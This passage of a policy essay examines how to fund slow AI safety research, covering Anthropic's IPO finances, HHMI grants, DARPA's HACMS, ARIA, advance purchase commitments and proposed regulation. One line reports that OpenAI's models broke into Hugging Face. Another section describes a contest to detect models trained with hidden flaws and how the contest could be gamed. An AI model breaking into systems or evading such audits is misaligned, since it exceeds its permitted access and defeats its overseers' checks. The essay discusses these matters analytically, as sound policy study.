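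Formal power can fail, as it did at OpenAI after the non-profit board used its authority to dismiss Altman in 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The board could replace the chief executive, but it couldn't make employees stay or investors keep funding the company. Anthropic's Trust has not yet faced such a test in public.

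### Control without a budget

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on 19 November 2026. They closed the first day 17% above that price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and fell to $88.91 the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the public sale at a record $81.3 billion. After two weeks of trading, it is too early to tell whether going public has changed the company's research.

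*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to net about $117 billion from the public sale, extra shares for the underwriters and a private sale to other companies. It plans to use the money for general corporate purposes, including computing power. It also has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September, equal to about 60% of the net proceeds.

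Suppliers such as Google and AMD can't vote their Class N shares on general matters, but their contracts set conditions on some of Anthropic's financing and on what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that there is no evidence of a supplier using those rights to apply pressure. Even so, a company with large fixed payments has to keep earning, whoever elects its directors. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Investors could be willing to wait for returns on data centres but not for results from alignment theory.

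Slow research would be better protected by ring-fenced funding, meaning money, staff or computing power that managers can't divert to other uses. Anthropic's share structure determines who elects directors and wins votes, but not how much the company spends on safety. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for Superalignment looked more like a ring-fence, but nobody outside the company could enforce it. The licence fee that helped fund Bell Labs was closer to a ring-fence than either, because it arrived every year whether or not the previous year's research had produced anything.

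A frontier lab could afford a similar fee. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so a 1% fee would have raised $168 million. On the assumptions used earlier, Anthropic may have spent roughly $300 million on computing for all its safety research that quarter, and the fee would have equaled more than half of that.

Anthropic has set aside much more than that for its Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg reports that the fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $75 billion at the price on 20 November. The fund could support slow safety research, but it could also spend everything on other good causes. If a rival displaced Anthropic, the fund would also lose most of its value just when the public might need research that the company could no longer afford. Selling some shares early would reduce that risk.

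Ring-fenced funding can protect bad research as well as good. Guaranteed repayment may have protected bad research at the electric utilities, and a safety team with guaranteed money might spend ten years on a theory that failed in the second year. A lab could fix the total budget for long-term research for several years but let independent reviewers move money between projects, so that ending a failed project would not cut funding for the rest.

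## Which outside funders have sustained work that pays late?

A lab's managers can move its own research budget to other uses at any time, but they can't redirect an outside funder's money. Outside funders differ in how long they commit, how they treat failure and who pays once the grant ends. The best evidence that these terms matter comes from American biology, where two large funders support similar scientists on very different terms.

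### Howard Hughes grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, mostly funds specific projects, typically for three to five years. Applicants plan their experiments far ahead, and a failed project makes renewal difficult. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, chooses scientists instead of projects and lets them change direction. It usually appoints them for five years and renews them at least once. If it drops them, it funds them for two more years so they can find other money without closing their labs. In Manso's theory, terms like these encourage people to explore.

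In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended on grants from NIH and others. HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of its support. To correct for this, the economists estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from factors such as earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding and career age. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

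| Papers published after appointment | HHMI scientists compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the most cited 5% | 55% more |
| Among the most cited 1% | About 96% more |
| Less successful than any of the scientist's earlier papers | 35% more |

The last figure comes from a simpler comparison that doesn't adjust for each scientist's earlier output. It is still useful, because we wouldn't expect HHMI scientists to publish more failures if HHMI had only picked rising stars. They also moved into newer topics. When they applied for NIH grants as well, reviewers scored their proposals worse than the prize winners', though the HHMI scientists may have put less effort into applying for grants they didn't need.

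For three years after the appointments, the two groups' output was about the same. It began to diverge only after four or five years, so a funder who checked after three would have seen no benefit. HHMI seems to allow for this delay. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of those remaining at the second, and recent achievements clearly improved a scientist's chances of renewal only at the second.

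HHMI scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues could not separate the effects of long appointments, freedom, detailed feedback and larger budgets. HHMI's judges may also have recognised people who were about to try something new anyway. The study is good evidence for giving proven researchers long, flexible support, but it doesn't show that an untested alignment theory group would make equally good use of the same freedom.

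### DARPA's hack-resistant helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, usually gives a programme a goal, a budget and an end date. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to build vehicles that remote attackers could not take over. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes three 18-month phases, each ending with professional hackers attacking the vehicles.

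Before the work began, the hackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their source code and their documentation. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with formal methods and returned it after 16 months. The hackers spent another six weeks on it and failed to break in. The new version kept almost all of the old one's functions, but only about 80% of its satellite-guided navigation.

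Boeing's engineers applied the same methods to Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter. After their first attempts failed, they got access to the part of the computer that ran the camera. They could not reach anything else from there, even when the team repeated the test in flight with two pilots aboard. The tests excluded physical tampering and assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and DARPA was reporting on its own programme. But the same kind of attack had succeeded before the rebuild, so the result is convincing within those limits.

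HACMS cost about $106 million over six budget years, based on the sum of figures, some of them planned amounts, in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2013) and the 2015 and 2017 editions. It could produce results this quickly partly because others had already worked for years on seL4 and CompCert. The hacking tests also gave DARPA an intermediate measure of progress every 18 months, which most alignment theory lacks.

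Few defence companies then adopted the methods. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Richards, writing from inside DARPA, attributes this partly to how the US government pays for weapons. It funds development and then lets the manufacturer sell copies at a reasonable profit. A better design method earns the manufacturer a return only during development, even though a flaw in a finished system can cost 300 to 1,000 times as much to fix as one caught at the start. The manufacturer also can't prove how much it saved, because nobody knows what a flaw would have cost if engineers had found it later. To adopt the methods, it would have to retrain its staff and change engineering processes that it regards as a competitive advantage.

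DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) dates the programme's successful demonstration to 2016. Nine years later, the agency was still trying to get the armed forces to use the tools. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months each to find out how much time, money and expertise adoption takes. DARPA and the armed services share the costs. DARPA reports that the Air Force planned to use the methods on its MQ-9 Reaper drone. A public funder can therefore pay for a verification tool that works and still see little reduction in risk for years. If an AI lab gains as little from preventing later harm as a defence manufacturer does, it may also need someone else to pay for adoption.

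### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now heads Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, worked on the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could help run systems such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with such checks in place.

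ARIA has since changed the plan several times:

- In November 2025 it cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's tools. It moved the £18 million for that strand, about 30% of the total budget, into the tools themselves.
- It later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications such as energy and supply chains, and made cybersecurity the main focus. Teams that already had first-round money kept it until their projects were due to end.
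- In May 2026 a new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, writes that an international agreement on the original kind of check had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The first change came just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because ordinary frontier models were likely to gain the necessary abilities soon. Stopping was sensible if that forecast was right, but the applicants had wasted their effort and may hesitate before writing ARIA another long proposal.

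Dalrymple also said the programme turned to software and cybersecurity partly because shorter timelines meant it had to make an impact sooner, and because feedback comes faster in information technology. ARIA has no competitor that could take its market, so this is evidence that a funder can turn away from slow work even without competitive pressure.

Most of the benefit from ARIA's £18 million may still come late, since Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends. The tools include a common mathematical language for describing software, machines and uncertain events, which is as ambitious as anything in the original plan. ARIA kept work that AI companies probably would not do and cut work they were likely to do without its funding. It has yet to decide who will maintain the tools after 2027.

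### Industry consortia

Companies that would all benefit from the same research can share its cost. American electric utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the early 1970s, after a huge blackout in 1965 and proposals in Congress for a federal research agency funded by a charge on electricity. Members contributed according to their size and could usually pass the cost on to customers.

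EPRI lost support in the 1990s, when utilities expecting competition cut their collaborative research. It responded by letting members choose which programmes to pay for. That helped it survive, but it also gave each utility a reason to pick the programmes that would help its own business soonest.

SEMATECH began in 1987 with 14 American chipmakers that were losing market share to Japanese competitors. The US government roughly matched their contributions, at about $100 million a year, until 1996. The members were reluctant to share their best manufacturing methods, so SEMATECH soon concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership reduced a company's own research spending by about 9%, probably because members stopped duplicating one another's work. If so, the companies had good reason to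 fund SEMATECH themselves, and it did continue after the subsidy ended.

Suppose three AI labs formed a consortium to fund the slow project in the running example, which costs 10 and yields 40 after eight years. Each pays 3.3 and captures a third of the benefit. At a 3% discount rate and with no risk of displacement, each lab's share is worth 10.5 today, so all three should join. A 20% displacement hazard reduces that value to 2.1, which is less than each lab pays, so none should join. A consortium can make up for spillovers among its members, but each member may still fear being displaced before the benefits arrive. A government that paid at least 37% of the cost would make joining worthwhile again.

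### Who maintains the tools?

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit that builds one scientific tool or dataset with a full-time team, usually over about five years. It suits work that needs more engineering than a university group can provide but would not earn a company enough money. The Lean FRO, which maintains the Lean proof assistant, is one example. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and ten years later donors, including the Simons and Sloan foundations, paid for a separate organisation to develop it.

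Microsoft paid for Lean's early years, and donors took over once it had users but no obvious way to make money from them. Much of the recent work on AI-written proofs depends on Lean. The donor-funded organisation's original five-year plan ends in 2028, but users will need Lean's bugs fixed for much longer. A fixed term encourages a team to finish something useful, though it is less suitable for ongoing maintenance.

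Germany has used public money to pay for software maintenance through its Sovereign Tech Fund, which started in 2022 and is now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency. The fund commissions specific improvements to open-source software that many other programs depend on. By late 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects. The average of roughly €380,000 per project is far more than OpenSSL received in donations before Heartbleed.

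The agency doesn't need a return on what it spends, so it can fund software that every company uses but none wants to pay for. But its money comes from a budget that Germany's parliament votes on each year, and its successes are hard to see. If a project fixes a weakness before anyone exploits it, nobody can say how much damage the repair prevented. Richards described the same problem in the defence industry.

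### Pledged, approved and paid

Announcements about AI safety funding often mix up pledges, approved grants and payments. A pledge is a promise to spend money, an approved grant commits it to a particular project, and a payment lets someone hire staff. The amounts can differ widely, even at an experienced public agency. Early in 2015, DARPA planned to spend $34.5 million on HACMS in the 2016 budget year, but its 2017 budget document lists $20.5 million for that year.

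| Funder | Amount | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Budget for about three and a half years |
| The Alignment Project | £27 million | Money available in February 2026, including for later grants |
| Coefficient Giving | $36 million | One grant, to Redwood Research |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | A pledge for health and AI resilience, with no deadline |
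| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Initial commitments from labs and donors in 2023 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | A grant programme announced in 2023 |

The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. OpenAI later added £5.6 million, about a fifth of a total that had grown to £27 million. Applicants could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million, and the first round approved grants for 60 projects. Even if those projects had received all the money, they would have averaged £450,000 each, enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two.

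Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gives away money mainly for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. It also made a large grant to Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could call on an experienced team at short notice because outside funders had already paid to build it.

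The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is by far the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. It covers curing diseases as well as AI resilience, a category that could include both quick defences against cyberattacks and slow research on verification. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on all its causes. At $1 billion a year, the pledge would take 25 years to spend.

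The last two funds in the table drew on the labs' own money. The AI Safety Fund began with $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, about 3% of what Anthropic may have spent on computing for safety research in one quarter of 2026. OpenAI's Fast Grants, which Eric Schmidt helped to fund, ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and included one-year fellowships for graduate students. HHMI scientists, by contrast, usually have five years before their first review, which is lenient.

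### Money that depends on AI shares

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, about four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan points out that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November. The $40 billion would be spread across all causes, but if 1% went to long-horizon safety research, that would be $400 million a year, almost four times the total cost of HACMS.

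Stan mainly worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their share prices. Donors whose fortunes are in Anthropic or OpenAI shares may also be reluctant to fund research that could embarrass those companies or slow them down. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation each have most of their wealth in the company they are connected to.

Tying safety funders' money to AI companies' share prices has one advantage. If AI advances faster than expected, the companies will probably be worth more, and funders will have more to spend when the need is greatest. If progress stalls, funders will have less to spend, but some of the danger will also recede. The link works badly when prices fall for another reason, as they might if investors decided that AI companies can't make a profit while the models kept improving. A serious accident could also lower share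 prices just as it showed why the research was needed.

Slow projects suffer most from such swings, because a team that loses its funding in year four may have nothing usable to leave behind. A donor can prevent this by selling shares at the start and moving the money into safe assets. If those assets earn 3% a year, the donor needs to set aside about 89% of the total budget to spend it evenly over eight years. The donor gives up any later rise in the shares, but the team can finish its work whatever happens to Anthropic or OpenAI.

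### Funders who expect AI soon

A charity has no rivals to displace it, but it may believe that AI will soon transform the world and make today's research irrelevant. The present-value formula treats that risk the same way as the risk of displacement. A funder who puts the yearly hazard at 20% sees an even chance of transformation within three and a half years. It values the slow project at 6.4, as the lab did in the earlier example, and should also refuse to pay 10 for it.

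The project breaks even at a hazard of about 14.3% a year, which puts the halfway point a little under five years away. A funder whose halfway point is ten years away would value the project at about 18 and should fund it. Two charities with identical goals can therefore reach opposite decisions because their forecasts differ by a few years, and nobody can forecast AI that precisely.

The calculation is too pessimistic about some research because it assigns no value to a result after the transformation. A verified controller for a power grid could still be useful after it, and a half-finished theory might help direct AI researchers before it. Grant terms are a more practical problem, because HHMI's scientists began to pull ahead only after four or five years. A funder who expects the transformation within three years has little reason to offer the kind of support that worked for them.

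## Can rules and rewards bring the payoff forward?

Grants pay for slow research but don't make its results any more valuable to a lab. Governments and other large buyers can try to change that by promising to buy the results, which gives the lab a larger share of their value. If they also buy partial results, the lab gets paid sooner. Under a rule that binds every competitor, a lab has less to lose from slowing down, because its rivals have to slow down too. Governments could also require labs to spend a minimum on safety, whatever the labs think it is worth.

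### Buying vaccines in advance

An advance purchase commitment is a promise, made before firms invest, to buy a product that meets a given specification. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the problem the donors wanted to solve. A vaccine maker pays for research and factories first and negotiates the price afterwards. By then it can't get its money back, so buyers can push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose. A firm that foresees this builds too small a factory or never develops the vaccine.

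Under the scheme, firms competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. A firm that promised to supply 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million, paid as a subsidy on its first sales. GSK and Pfizer each made that promise in 2010. The donors tied the money to capacity because, with only a per-dose subsidy, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

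By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine, and there was enough for over 50 million children a year. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped design the scheme, cite an estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many of those lives the commitment saved, since the vaccine might have reached poor countries without it.

Gavi, which ran the advance commitment for the pneumococcal vaccine, supported the rotavirus vaccine without one. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in eligible countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. A single comparison is weak evidence for that number, and *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews, recommends testing how robust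 the estimates are.

Activists objected that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Both firms later kept supplying it at $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start. The economists reply that underpaying is the worse mistake. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse the lower price.

This case is a limited guide to slow research, mainly because the product was nearly ready. Vaccines against the right strains were already in late-stage trials, so the money mostly paid for factories. Another vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019, but its development had also received substantial direct funding. The scheme probably sped up adoption, but it provides little evidence that a promise to buy can prompt research that would not otherwise happen.

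Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is. They think more distant targets might bring larger benefits, but politicians have little reason to work on a project that pays off after they leave office. They suggest launching several commitments together, some of which would produce results soon.

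### What would a buyer of safety pay for?

Suppose a public buyer wanted a lab to take on the slow project in the running example. A lab that captures a third of the benefit and faces a 20% displacement hazard values the project at 2.1, which is 7.9 less than it costs. The table shows how much the buyer would have to promise to close that gap.

| When the buyer pays | If a displaced lab forfeits the payment | If the team can collect it anyway |
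|---|---|---|
| On completion, in year eight | 50 | 10 |
| For an intermediate result, in year two | 12.5 | 8.4 |

A buyer should not promise a reward of 50 for research with a benefit of 40. The buyer could instead pay for an early result, or write a contract that stays in force if the lab loses its place in the race, perhaps by letting the researchers take the contract to another employer. If the buyer is a government, the lab also has to trust it to honour the promise after two elections.

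A formally verified component, such as a sandbox, is the easiest of these products to specify. The buyer would publish the theorem, the permitted assumptions and the required speed of the software, and a proof assistant would check the proof. A supplier might still deliver something no lab wanted to use. In the vaccine scheme, countries paid part of the price, which Kremer and his co-authors consider an important market test when a product is still far off. Labs could likewise pay part of the price of each component they installed.

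Security levels are harder to buy, because nobody can show that a data centre would keep out the most capable states. A buyer could pay for each measure on a list, such as an isolated network, and add a bonus if hired hackers failed to get in. DARPA judged its helicopter by a similar test.

The buyer might also pay for an auditing tool that finds planted flaws. Suppose organisers train hidden flaws into 20 models, leave another 20 alone, and reward any tool that identifies at least 18 of the flawed models with at most two false alarms. Developers could earn the reward years before anyone knew whether the tool would catch a deceptive model in real use. Cancer research suggests that early measures like this can attract private money.

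Rewards also invite gaming. All the planted flaws in this example come from extra training, which may leave traces of its own in a model's activations. A tool that detected those traces would win the reward even if it couldn't detect deception. If a lab used it to check a model that had become deceptive during ordinary training, the tool might miss the deception.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that a worker with several tasks will neglect some of them if the employer rewards only the one that is easy to measure. A larger reward can make the neglect worse. A team might improve its score fastest by studying how organisers usually plant flaws, and the buyer would then be paying for that instead of for research on deception.

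Organisers can make gaming harder by giving the clean models an equal amount of harmless extra training, keeping their methods secret, and changing the people who plant the flaws. They can also hold back part of the payment until the tool has found problems in real models, which protects the buyer but restores some of the delay that early payment was meant to remove. Firms will also lobby over the specification, since each will want one that its own approach can meet but that rules out its rivals' approaches.

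### A minimum share for safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, including interpretability and better ways to evaluate dangerous abilities. It also suggested that governments use prizes and advance purchase commitments.

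For Anthropic, a third would be more than five times the 6% of research computing power it reported for safety in July 2026. On the rough assumptions used earlier, its quarterly spending on safety computing would rise from about $300 million to $1.7 billion.

A lab that must spend a minimum on safety still chooses which safety projects to fund, and it still ranks quick ones above slow ones. But a large enough minimum could lead it to fund slow research once the good quick projects ran out. Suppose a lab has a research budget of 100 and can find only 15 worth of useful quick projects. It could spend 6 on safety without funding any slow work, but if it had to spend 33, it would need another 18 worth of projects, and some of those would probably be slow. This works only if the rule excludes the cost of running safeguards, because otherwise the lab could meet the minimum with monitoring alone.

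Regulators would also have to distinguish safety work from capability work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A lab could honestly have classified it as either. If regulators count such work as safety, labs can meet much of the minimum with research they would have done anyway. If regulators exclude it, labs have less reason to fund interpretability research that also helps engineers build better models.

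A rule could reserve part of the minimum for projects that will take at least three years to pay off. But a failing project can look just like a slow one for three years, so a lab could assign weak researchers to these projects and report that it had complied. Outside reviewers would need the power to end such projects.

Even if labs honestly met a minimum safety share, it might achieve less than its size suggests, because labs in Gan's model respond to a higher safety share by racing faster with the rest of their computing power. The effect also depends on whether the computing power used for safety would otherwise have gone to serving customers or to capability research.

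### The White House accord and existing laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its terms. Each company commits to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

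The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The controls cover training and everyday use as well as tests before release, but the terms include no research budget and no target for later years. An auditor has to establish whether today's controls work as intended, not whether they would hold against a much more capable model. The accord might still indirectly help research that pays off late, because companies that must pay for yearly audits are potential customers for better auditing tools. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, so they could add longer-term goals.

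California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

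None of these laws requires a lab to fund research for models it hasn't planned yet. The information they produce may be their slowest benefit to arrive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks to improve later policies. Years of incident reports could also show researchers which failures recur, though no single lab has much reason to collect such a record for everyone.

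Competition has also weakened rules before they took effect. A draft of Trump's June 2026 executive order would have given the government 90 days to review frontier models before release. The signed version allows 30 days, a change that followed industry pushback, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) suggests that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome in a competitive industry.

### Amodei's speed limits

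Amodei goes further than the accord. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. His November essay opposes a full pause but outlines a law with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

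- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
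- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three would mostly create more fast work, while the last two would give slow research more time. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose labs produce a much stronger model every six months, and a 90-day wait adds its full length to each cycle. Progress would then take about one and a half times as long, so a danger five years away would be seven and a half years away. The eight-year project would still finish too late, but a seven-year project would finish in time. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, which on the same assumptions would delay the danger by less than five months. Both delays are upper limits, since labs could keep working with older models during the wait.

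If the rule slowed the contest between labs by the same proportion, it would also lower the displacement hazard from 20% to about 13% a year. A lab that captured the whole benefit would then value the slow project at 10.8, just above its cost of 10, but a lab that captured only a third would value it at 3.6 and still refuse it. Pacing therefore works much better when something else, such as an advance purchase commitment, raises the share of the benefit that a lab captures.

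OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, labs would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Competition could then give labs a reason to fund slow research. If tests alone weren't enough to pass a threshold, the first lab with a convincing interpretability or verification method could move ahead while the others waited. But labs would also have a strong reason to lobby for a standard they could meet with ordinary tests.

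None of this is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that even if most companies behave safely, one that doesn't can put the public at risk.

### Security standards and liability

A security standard that takes effect several years from now could more directly encourage investments that pay off slowly. If every frontier lab had to meet a given level of security by 2030, chip designers would know they had customers for the necessary features, and no lab would lose ground to a domestic rival by paying for them.

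Car pollution offers a precedent. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within five or six years, although nobody yet had a practical way to do it. Regulators extended the deadlines, and some of the cuts took until the early 1980s, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The rule produced a technology that carmakers had little commercial reason to develop. The precedent is weaker for AI security, because inspectors could measure exhaust emissions but have no comparable way to measure whether a data centre would resist a foreign intelligence agency.

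Liability raises the share of safety research's benefit that a lab captures, because it makes the lab pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. It does less for slow research, because a lab that expects to be overtaken or go bankrupt may not expect to be around to pay.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes making labs pay for part of the risk of a disaster before it happens. Courts would charge extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become disasters too large for any company to cover. For example, an AI system might cause $10 million of damage in an accident that had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $20 trillion. A lab worth $1 trillion would fall $19 trillion short of covering the larger disaster, so the court would add a ten-thousandth of that shortfall, or $1.9 billion, to the damages for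 the small accident. Research that made such accidents less likely would then save the lab money much sooner.

Courts would have to estimate that probability, and lawyers would dispute even its order of magnitude. The extra damages in this example are also 190 times the actual harm, while the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple. Small accidents are an intermediate measure too, so a lab might prevent them with better filters and leave the chance of a disaster unchanged.

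### Would rules protect the leading labs?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large labs can spread the fixed costs of compliance over a single family of models, but companies that make many small, specialised ones can't. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

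A regulator might want to include small models for that reason, but compliance would cost just as much. A better answer is to exempt small developers from the most expensive duties, as SB 53 does by reserving many of its requirements for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Some protection for incumbents might help research that pays off late, since a lab that fears new rivals less has less reason to discount late benefits. AT&T's monopoly helped sustain Bell Labs for decades. But Microsoft neglected security while it dominated PC operating systems. A government that shelters leading labs from competition should therefore ask for specific research in return.

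Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because American rules don't bind Chinese labs. When Trump rejected the earlier draft of his executive order, he said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and strong security for models and research secrets.

His plan therefore needs some of the slow security work to be finished already. If a foreign government can steal the best models, slowing down at home gives it time to catch up. Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights, but the strongest protections will take years.

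Rules can also lock in methods that stop being useful. A law written in 2024 might have required labs to study their models with sparse autoencoders, just before Google DeepMind's team moved away from them. Governments are slow to correct such mistakes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who speaks very slowly.

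SB 53 avoids this problem by letting companies design their own safety practices and giving the state power to check their claims. With that flexibility, a lab can easily comply through fast work alone. Lawmakers could instead specify the evidence a lab must produce by a certain date, such as an independent audit that finds most hidden flaws, and leave the method open. They would have to revise the test regularly as labs learned to pass it.
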